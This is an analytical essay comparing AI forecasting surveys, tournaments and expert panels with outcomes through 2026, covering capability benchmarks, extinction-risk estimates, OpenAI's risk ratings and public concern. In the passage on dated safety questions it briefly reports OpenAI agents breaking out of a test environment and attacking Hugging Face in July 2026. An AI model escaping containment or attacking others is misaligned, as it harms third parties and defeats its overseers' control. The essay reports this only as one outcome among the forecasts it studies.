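The survey's best-known figure is the estimated date for high-level machine intelligence, its term for machines that can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents also estimate when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, which the survey calls full automation of labour.

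| Round | Even odds of high-level machine intelligence | Even odds of full automation of labour | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | late 2130s | 5% |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 5% |

AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* put the arrival of high-level machine intelligence at 2059, which later corrections to the data and code changed to 2060. Either way, the forecast date had barely changed since 2016, although language models had gone from a niche subject to the centre of the field in those six years. The date then moved thirteen years earlier in about fourteen months.

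ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between those two rounds, and forecasters should update when they learn something surprising, so a large revision isn't a fault in itself. However, the forecasts for specific tasks moved much less. For the 32 tasks that appeared in both rounds, the average date moved only one year earlier, and the dates for 11 of them moved later. It is hard to see why the same news should move the forecast for doing all tasks thirteen years earlier.

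The wider pool of respondents doesn't seem to explain the change, because Grace and colleagues found that adding four venues had no notable effect on opinion. More likely, few respondents had a firm estimate of such a distant date, so a change of mood in the field could shift their answers by many years. If so, the earlier stability was also weak evidence of accuracy, since two surveys could agree on 2060 just because people tend to say "about forty years" when they don't know.

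The wording of the question affects forecasts even more than the year of the survey. In 2023, respondents who were given fixed probabilities and asked for years put even odds of high-level machine intelligence at 2040. Those who were given fixed years and asked for probabilities put it at 2057. AI Impacts randomly assigned each person one version, so the gap must come from the format. The published date of 2047 gives the two groups equal weight.

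Grace and her colleagues don't know which version is more accurate. One possible cause is that respondents who see a list running to 50 years assume a wait of several decades is normal. The effect went in the same direction in 2016 and 2022.

The gap between tasks and occupations is larger still, at about 70 years. An occupation consists largely of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do all or nearly all jobs. Differences between the questions might account for part of the gap. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume no major disruption to science. Before answering the question about full automation, respondents had to estimate automation dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular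 jobs may have reminded them of obstacles that people overlook when they consider "every task".

An official who consulted the 2023 survey could therefore have quoted 2040, 2047, 2057 or 2116. Comparing survey rounds is safer than relying on any one of these dates, because AI Impacts kept the same mix of wordings and any constant distortion largely cancels out. The fixed-years group alone shows that the shift was real. Its estimate in 2023 was 34 years, shorter than the combined estimate of 37 years from both groups in 2022, even though the fixed-years wording produces later dates.

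None of the dates forecast for human-level AI has come due, but the 2023 respondents' forecast of a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027 soon will. If it doesn't arrive by then, we will learn very little, since an event with a 10% chance should fail to happen nine times out of ten.

### The answers about safety

Respondents also divide 100% probability among five possible long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome has been 5% in every round for which AI Impacts has given figures. The average fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, and the share of respondents who gave that outcome at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. These estimates fell even though researchers had come to expect human-level machines sooner.

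Nobody can score these probabilities, but a grader can check whether they are stable, consistent with each other and representative of the people AI Impacts meant to survey.

Respondents' estimates of extinction risk have been more stable than their forecasts of dates. In both 2022 and 2023, the median estimate was 5%, and the mean about 16%, for the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". This stability doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, since forecasts for unsolved mathematics problems were also fairly stable and turned out to be badly wrong.

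The results for consistency are mixed. AI Impacts gave different people three versions of the extinction question in 2023:

| Possible cause and period | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, at any time | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI, at any time | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The answer for 100 years is lower than the answer for all time, as it should be. The third row makes less sense, because losing control of AI is one way AI advances could cause extinction and can't be more likely than all the ways together. Random variation between the groups would produce a gap this large in the means less than 1% of the time. Naming a specific cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. The inconsistency is small compared with the 70-year gap between tasks and occupations, but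 it suggests that the difference between 5% and 10% means little.

Another dispute is whether the respondents were unusually worried. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by describing the topic in its 2023 invitation only as "the future of AI progress", and by paying respondents. About 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. The most persuasive check is that the median was also 5% among respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, so committed safety advocates can't have produced the result.

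85% of the people AI Impacts contacted did not take part. At least half of the respondents gave 5% or more, but those respondents are only about one in thirteen of the people contacted. The known differences between respondents and non-respondents would bias the results in opposite directions. Women were less likely to respond and expected less extreme outcomes. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were also less likely to respond, but gave earlier dates and higher risks. The 5% is therefore a reasonable estimate of what researchers at these venues would say, though AI Impacts can't rule out that non-respondents would have answered differently.

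Who is asked makes a much bigger difference. The organisers of a public event at Harvard University asked their audience nearly the same question and got a mean of 50.5%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). In February 2026, 59 people about to attend a summit for leaders in AI safety gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. They have studied the subject far more than most AI researchers, but many chose their careers because they thought the risk was high, so their answers don't show how much of the difference comes from knowledge and how much from selection. The group's median date for even odds of artificial general intelligence was 2033, a forecast that can later be checked.

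Machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven took part in the 2023 survey and later regretted it. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he complains that the survey's questions encourage speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen, and that this distracts from more urgent problems. Grace replies that it is important to know whether most AI researchers take the risk seriously. That is a fair defence of the survey as a record of opinion, but it gives less support to using the 5% figure as a forecast.

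Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports a survey that let researchers describe their worries in their own words. Only 3% were most worried about existential risk. This can be consistent with Grace's results, because a person can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about something likelier. Grace's respondents showed a similar pattern. When they rated eleven scenarios for the next thirty years, 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, the highest figure for any scenario, and 73% thought the same about dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses. These ratings are hard to test later, because respondents may have meant that a scenario was likely, that it would be terrible, or both.

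Support for safety research has grown. The share of respondents who wanted society to give it a higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 69% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. In 2023, 54% considered alignment a very important problem or among the most important in the field, but respondents did not generally think alignment was more valuable to work on than other problems in AI.

Respondents in 2023 also disagreed about how fast AI should progress. About 35% said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% said faster progress would. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Opinion may well have shifted in those three years, but the two results aren't directly comparable because the 2023 question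 had no option for stopping.

A few of the safety questions have dates. In 2023, 82% of respondents thought it likely or very likely that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals. OpenAI agents did so in July 2026, 17 years before 2043, when they broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Respondents were more doubtful that leading systems would "take actions to attain power", the only one of eleven traits to which the median respondent gave less than even odds.

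Another question, which can be graded in 2028, is whether users of typical leading systems will be able to learn the true reasons for a system's choices, in terms people can understand. Only 20% of respondents thought this was more likely than not. A grader will need more than a convincing explanation from a model to conclude that the majority was wrong, because the explanation may not match how the model reached its answer.

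## Forecasting tournaments and standing expert panels

The researchers who answer AI Impacts' survey gain nothing from being right, and nobody asks them to defend their numbers. Forecasting tournaments reward accurate forecasts, and some also make participants explain their reasoning to people who disagree.

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting methods, ran the largest tournament on threats to humanity from June to October 2022. In this Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts answered 172 questions about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. Some questions covered the next two years and others extended to 2100. Because some answers won't be known until 2100, the institute paid bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive arguments and correctly predicted what the others would forecast.

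Experts and superforecasters disagreed a good deal about the long run. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe (the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years) by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. They disagreed most about AI. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

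### The tournament's first results

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. Four of these were about AI's scores on tests, which were much higher than both groups had expected. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated the probability each group had given to the actual results.

| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
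| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On the Olympiad, the experts were only slightly less wrong than the superforecasters. The experts gave the result that occurred a probability of 8.6%, for a squared error of 0.84, and the superforecasters gave it 2.3%, for a squared error of 0.95. Across all four tests, the product of the experts' probabilities is about 65 times that of the superforecasters. That ratio greatly overstates the difference in skill, because the four results share a cause, the general improvement of language models.

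Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had predicted 320,000 and the experts 600,000. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, so they were more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology.

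The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

However, the no-change baseline and a rule that simply extended the recent trend both did at least as well as individual participants. The baseline must have done very badly on the AI tests, where scores rose steeply, so its overall result must come from the questions about rare events and slow-moving quantities. The tournament therefore gives no reason to prefer the baseline for predicting AI capabilities.

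The median of all participants' forecasts did better than most individual forecasts, by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that it beat the no-change baseline, but it did not beat the trend rule. Combining forecasts works because some individual errors cancel out. Suppose three people put an event at 10%, 20% and 60%. If it doesn't happen, their squared errors average 0.14, while the median forecast of 20% has a squared error of 0.04.

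If the event does happen, the individual errors average 0.54 and the median's error is 0.64, because the median leaves out the one person who took the event seriously. A median therefore can't correct a mistake that most of the crowd shares, such as excessive caution about AI. Crowds may have this problem in other important fields too. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million forecasting questions, in which crowd forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

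### Why accuracy now says little about 2100

The institute had hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose long-run forecasts to believe. It ranked participants by their accuracy on the 38 questions and compared the rankings with their forecasts of the risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant, so the more accurate forecasters were not noticeably more or less worried than the others.

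A set of 38 questions measures skill imprecisely, which could hide a real relationship. A more basic problem is that the participants most and least worried about AI gave similar answers to 45 shorter-run questions, so the outcomes of those questions can do little to show which group is right about the distant future.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, makes this precise:

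new odds of catastrophe = old odds × (chance of the evidence if catastrophe is coming ÷ chance of the evidence if it is not)

The Forecasting Research Institute also brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned participants put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most.

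Raising a sceptic's probability of catastrophe from 0.12% to 20% would take evidence about 200 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. An event that is twice as likely in the first world only doubles the odds, so it would take nearly eight such events, all independent. A track record can show that a forecaster reasons well and doesn't exaggerate, but several years of good yearly forecasts can't settle a disagreement this large.

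Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of argument. They suspect that people look for evidence that confirms their beliefs when there is little risk of an embarrassing result. In support, they note that strong believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried other participants were.

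This is weak evidence against the worried side. If AI becomes dangerous only above a certain level of ability, a sensible forecaster would also give ordinary answers about 2024 and alarming ones about 2100.

The format may also have discouraged people from changing their minds. In comments on the institute's announcement, participants described slow written exchanges with mostly anonymous teammates, and one said they often waited more than a week for a reply. The dropout rate was 51% among experts and 19% among superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which gives a lot of attention to extinction risks, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so the experts' 6% estimate for extinction shouldn't be read as the view of specialists in general.

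The next large batch of questions comes due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### A panel that answers every month

A single tournament can't show how forecasters respond to news, so in June 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which gets new questions roughly every month and will run until 2028. Its 339 experts include computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions for comparison. For quantities, respondents give a median and usually a range they think has a 50% chance of containing the outcome.

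Several questions have already come due or come close.

| Question | Median expert forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a programming test | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | At least 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| AI solves, or substantially helps solve, a Millennium Prize problem | 60% by 2040 | September 2026 |
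| Longest software task that AI completes with 80% success | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| AI beats superforecasters on a test called ForecastBench | 2030 | Roughly level by July 2026 |

The mathematics forecasts were the furthest off. Only 23% of the experts expected a FrontierMath score of at least 90% by 2030, and models passed that score more than four years early. The median member of the public expected 50%.

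On the Millennium problems, the panel did better than the AI researchers whose median date was 2054. Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts in August and September 2025, a year before OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution. A quarter of the experts put the chance of an AI solution by 2040 above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%. The panel's 60% forecast was respectable, but the timing was a surprise. If a solution was equally likely in each remaining year, 60% by 2040 implies only about a 6% chance in the first year.

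The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the programming test within weeks of the survey. The median expert had expected that to take five years. A reader pointed out that the test then had only fifteen problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, while the four best earlier models had solved one each and three different ones between them. Five out of fifteen is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 12% to 62%, so the jump exaggerates how suddenly models improved. The forecast was still much too low, since Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%.

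METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates the longest software tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. The panel forecast this figure between 20 April and 11 May 2026. When the survey opened, the record was 1.5 hours at an 80% success rate. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model on 8 May, while the survey was still open. The model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, passing the public's median forecast more than seven months before the end of the year.

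The forecast about AI's forecasting ability is harder to judge. The median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench by 2028, while the experts expected this by 2030 and the public by 2033. According to de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), the institute announced in July 2026 that AI had probably matched the superforecasters, meaning that the remaining difference in scores was too small to distinguish from chance.

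Many respondents had warned that an early win would mean little, for reasons listed in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. The human scores date from 2024 and come from different questions, access to weather or share-price data helps on many questions, and developers enter so many systems that one may win by luck. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in this argument, but the objections are reasonable. They matter less now that AI systems also do well in open competitions. De Neufville counts five among the top ten in a competition that the forecasting platform Metaculus ran in the summer of 2026.

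Panel members have revised their views in response to such news. In 2025 and again in spring 2026, they rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, while the superforecasters' average started lower and rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89. This is a more encouraging sign than the 2022 tournament gave, although panel members were rating AI's importance, not estimating extinction risk.

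The panel is still cautious about human-level AI. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it by 2050. That date assumes agreement this century, so the overall chance reaches 50% later, probably in the second half of the 2050s.

### Todd's review of eighteen months of forecasts

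The writer Benjamin Todd joined the panel in August 2025. In October 2026, he compared his own and other people's forecasts with what had happened. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies had mostly been a little too optimistic. As a rule of thumb, he suggests that what the leaders said would happen in six months took six to eighteen months.

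He informally compares published forecasts with outcomes and judges whether the forecasts were too fast or too slow, without calculating Brier scores. For his own panel forecasts, he also checks whether the outcome fell inside the range he had given. Three outcomes did, and his forecasts for the other two were much too slow. One of those was for FrontierMath, where he had expected 32% by the end of 2026. He also gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve a major open mathematics problem by December 2027, partly because he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and making real discoveries.

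Todd gives two reasons his forecasts were too slow. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how test scores grow. A score that rises from 2% to 4% in one year will reach 10% three years later if it keeps gaining two points a year, which is the natural assumption, but 32% if it keeps doubling.

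Forecasters underestimated AI revenue, as they had the test results. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's figures they had $100 billion in July. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment, though the no-change baseline would have done well on those questions too.

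The survey's design may partly explain one of the apparent underestimates. Todd reports that most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and that the real figure was 5.7%. Murphy and colleagues note that they had given respondents a starting value of 2% for late 2024, taken from an early version of a study whose authors later revised the figure to about 4.1%. Respondents who said 4% were therefore predicting that the share would double. If the 5.7% is comparable with the revised figure, the share grew by only about 40%, so these respondents overestimated the growth even though their forecast was too low.

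Todd's ranking of forecasters has other weaknesses. He chose which forecasts to include, and he was one of the forecasters he scored. Most of his examples are about capabilities or things that follow closely from them, such as revenue, so their outcomes are probably correlated. He also covers a period of unusually fast progress, which would favor anyone who habitually predicts that things will happen soon.

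His rule of thumb is also generous, because it doesn't count missed deadlines as errors. Still, a government preparing for dangerous AI would lose less by acting a year too early than four years too late, and some of the panel's forecasts were off by four years.

Superforecasters may not keep predicting the slowest progress. In the panel's 2026 surveys, they expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert did, and their forecast for ForecastBench was also the earliest. They may have learned from a few clear mistakes.

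A larger doubt is that these findings may not apply to safety. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) argues that people with excellent records of forecasting AI capabilities have done worse on politics and culture, which increasingly determine how AI turns out. Forecasters can predict test scores well by extending a trend, but there is no similar trend for how a parliament will react. Todd's review can't be used to test this argument because it contains almost no forecasts about incidents, safeguards or laws.

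### The panel's forecasts of major risks

In its ninth survey, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the panel made forecasts about major risks. For several questions, the Forecasting Research Institute asked what would happen if AI progress up to 2030 was slow and left AI as a capable assistant, or if it was rapid and AI matched or surpassed the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

| Event | Median expert forecast | Status |
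|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity | 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 | Open |
| AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage | 62% by 2050 | Open |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI for 2026 | $25 billion if progress is slow, $31 billion if rapid | Open until the FBI publishes its 2026 figures |
| US, UK or EU restricts the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds | 25% by 2028, 50% by 2030, 75% by 2034 | Open |
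| Two of the eight democracies among the ten largest economies become authoritarian | About 25% by 2040 if progress is rapid | Open |

None of these questions had resolved when the institute published them. The question about restricting a release came closest to resolving, because of the US order against Anthropic's models in June 2026. The institute said it would watch the news about OpenAI's GPT-5.6 for an action that met its criteria. Respondents who expected an early restriction cited Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model. Those who expected a late one thought such voluntary restraint would make government action unnecessary.

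The overall catastrophe figures, which come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), don't show how much the estimates differ between slow and rapid progress. If progress is slow, the median expert puts the risk at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If it is rapid, the figures are 1%, 5% and 10%. The institute summarises this as a roughly fivefold increase, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the risk by 2030 is more than twelve times as high.

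These numbers can't be usefully checked, because the absence of a catastrophe by 2030 would fit forecasts of 0.08% and 1% almost equally well. In September 2026 the institute began publishing automated forecasts of the same kind of risk, which a group of leading AI models updates almost continuously. The models' good results on short-run questions are weak evidence that they are right about 2050, for the same reason that the participants' short-run results were weak evidence in 2022.

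The smaller harm event is a better test because it is much more likely to happen within a few years. Superforecasters gave it a 70% chance by 2050, and the public gave it 35%. Both expert groups estimated that, if it does happen, there is a 25% chance it will come by 2031 and a 50% chance it will come by 2035. For the median expert, this implies overall probabilities of roughly 15% by 2031 and 31% by 2035. Respondents most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Graders may well disagree about whether such an event was "AI-driven", particularly if people and software both made mistakes.

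The cybercrime question will probably be the first to produce a number, but each forecast assumes either slow or rapid progress up to 2030, so strictly speaking nobody can tell until then which one to compare with the losses for 2026. The FBI's figures also cover all cybercrime, including crimes committed without AI.

Even so, the forecasts look low. Reported losses doubled from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, or about 27% a year. If they keep growing at that rate, they will reach about $27 billion in 2026, $43 billion in 2028 and $87 billion in 2031. The median expert expects only $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow, and $70 billion even if it is rapid. Both figures are below the trend, and the same kind of extrapolation beat individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament.

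The panel's tenth survey, which ran from 16 June to 7 July 2026, asked about the benefits of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expects tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 500,000 people in 2050 if AI progress is rapid and 1.65 million if it is slow. Nearly all of the survey's forecasts cannot be checked for decades. One exception is how much American chatbot users would have to be paid to give up chatbots for a month in 2026. The median expert's forecast was about $450.

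## A one-year survey that asked about risk levels and public concern

Most of the panel's questions about major risks won't be resolved for years. AI Digest, a project that publishes explainers and demonstrations of AI, asked questions about risk that a grader could check within twelve months. Its survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had eleven questions about the end of 2025. Five were about scores on AI tests, four about OpenAI's ratings of how dangerous its own models were, one about AI companies' revenue, and one about public worry about technology.

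In *AI 2025 Forecasts*, Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) report on 421 respondents, whom they reached through social media, a mailing list and their networks. According to Epoch AI, 73% had some professional or academic experience of AI, but four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Three-quarters put the chance that it would lead to an extremely bad outcome above 10%. This was an unusually worried group, since only 38% of AI Impacts' respondents in 2023 had given that outcome at least a 10% chance.

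| Question | Value at the time | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges that contained the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
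| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | Under 0.5% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

The last column covers the respondents who also gave a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. Over all seven questions, about 77% of these ranges contained the outcome, which is close to the ideal 80%, but seven outcomes are too few to establish good calibration. The OSWorld share probably refers to an earlier official result of 66.3%.

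Despite their worries, the respondents did not generally overestimate what AI would do. Forecasters on Metaculus, who could revise their answers to the same questions during the year, were no more accurate overall. Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* was closer than AI Digest's medians on Cybench, OSWorld and revenue, but further off on the other three tests.

Accurate forecasts of test scores give little evidence about when human-level machines will arrive. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* suggests that the good score forecasts would "naively" support the group's median date of 2030, but respondents who expected such machines after 2030 forecast the scores at least as well as those who expected them sooner.

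### OpenAI's risk ratings

OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Framework rated a model's risk in four categories as low, medium, high or critical. The ratings described the model before OpenAI added safeguards. If a model rated high or critical, the company was supposed to reduce the risk before releasing it. AI Digest asked whether OpenAI would report a higher rating in each category by the end of 2025.

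| Category | Increase | Median forecast | Ruling | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Medium to high | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| Model autonomy, such as self-improvement or evading shutdown | Low to medium | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | Void | None |

Two of the answers came within weeks of the survey's close. o3-mini reached medium risk for autonomy, and Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, reached medium risk for cybersecurity. In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the framework with one that tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The company moved persuasion to other policies, such as its restrictions on political campaigning, so the survey's question about persuasion could no longer be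 answered.

The ruling on weapons is the most debatable. In May 2025 Binksmith and colleagues said they would declare this question ambiguous too, because the new framework tracked these threats differently, but they later ruled it a yes. By then OpenAI had classified its ChatGPT Agent as having high capability in biology, as described in *Risky Business* from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats. Lifland, who was in charge of the rulings, also took part in the survey anonymously. Metaculus ruled "yes" on cybersecurity and autonomy, but its version of the weapons question, *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st*, still had a 10% forecast and no ruling in July 2026.

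Under AI Digest's rulings, the median forecasts have a Brier score of (0.16 + 0.49 + 0.1225) ÷ 3, or about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. If the organisers had declared the weapons question void, as planned, the score would have been 0.14. The forecasters therefore look either no better than chance or fairly well informed, depending on one debatable ruling.

Even a score of 0.26 is not evidence of poor judgement. If the true probabilities had been exactly 60%, 30% and 65%, a forecaster who knew them would still have expected to score 0.23. The no-change baseline scored 1, the worst possible, because all three ratings rose.

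OpenAI also wrote the thresholds, ran the tests, announced the ratings and changed the framework during the year. A rating can rise because a model is more dangerous or because the company has become more cautious, and commercial pressure could delay an increase. NTI attributes the ChatGPT Agent rating to a belief that there was a risk of the agent meaningfully helping novices, which is weaker than a demonstration that it did. The three ratings aren't independent tests, because the general improvement of OpenAI's models contributed to all of them.

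### Why forecasters missed biology and hacking

Only a few dozen respondents explained their forecasts, so their reasons may not represent the whole group. On weapons, many argued that AI would struggle to help experts invent novel threats. Epoch AI thinks they were right about that, but a model could also meet OpenAI's threshold by giving people with only basic training, such as an introductory biology course, enough extra help to create a threat.

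Forecasters underestimated this second possibility, as superforecasters and biologists did before experiments on novices. Because the two conditions are joined by "or", someone who gives the first a 10% chance and the second a 40% chance should put the chance of at least one at 46%, if the two are independent.

Some respondents may also have expected OpenAI to avoid reporting a high rating. Epoch AI doubts that this was the main reason, since the same incentive applied to the other categories.

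Similar reasoning led to larger forecasting errors on Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions. The fastest human teams had taken between two minutes and 25 hours to solve each task. Some respondents thought the test was hard and didn't extrapolate from the existing trend. Others expected labs to keep high scores quiet, because evidence that a model could hack would bring more scrutiny. But Anthropic supplied the high score itself. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, notes that the company set up 39 of the 40 tasks and that its Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of them.

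The organisers had also given respondents an outdated best score of 35%, unaware that the US AI Safety Institute had measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. The median forecast implied a gain of 27 points. Adding that gain to 45% gives 72%, which would have halved the error.

The revenue question had the same fault. Its starting value of $4.7 billion relied on an August 2024 figure for OpenAI, but the real total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which from the correct base would have given about $22 billion. The companies reached $30.4 billion, so most of the error came from underestimating growth rather than from the old figure.

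### Public concern about AI

To measure public concern, AI Digest used Gallup's monthly question asking Americans to name the most important problem facing the country. People answer in their own words and can name more than one problem. Gallup puts answers about AI under "advancement of computers/technology", which had been getting less than 0.5%. The median respondent to AI Digest's survey expected that figure to be 2% by the end of 2025. A few forecast more than 5% because they thought job losses and fears about safety would make AI a leading issue.

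The official outcome of 0.625% looks more precise than it is. The prediction market page *What % of Americans will identify computers/technology advancement as the US's most*, on Manifold, defines the outcome as the average of the latest four monthly polls. Gallup (2026) publishes whole percentages and prints an asterisk for anything below 0.5%. The organisers probably counted the three months with an asterisk as 0.5% each, which averages to 0.625% with December's 1%. The true average may have been lower, but rounding could not have hidden one near 2%. A forecast of no change would have been off by about 0.2 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for the median forecast.

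The same measure so far gives little support to the idea that the forecasters were just early. From January to July 2026, Gallup recorded less than 0.5% in every month except April, when it recorded 1%. The next two polls it published also recorded 1%. Gallup interviewed about 1,200 people in July, and 1% of a poll that size is about a dozen people, so the apparent rise could easily be noise.

Other polls in 2026 found much wider concern. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8% thought it was developing too slowly. About eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reports that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival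 and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of workers feared technology could make their job obsolete, up from 20% a year earlier.

These results are compatible with Gallup's 1%, because people can worry about AI and still think something else is more urgent. In July, 28% named the government or poor leadership and 12% named immigration. Gallup's category may also miss some concern about AI, since a person who fears being replaced by software might answer "jobs", which Gallup would probably count under unemployment. Cotra calls the measure "a bit of an awkward metric" and would prefer to track AI's typical rank among issues.

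The forecast that concern would grow in 2025 was also wrong on broader measures, though it would have been right a year later. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) shows that the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. The share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs fell from 75% to 73% in 2025, then rose to 79%.

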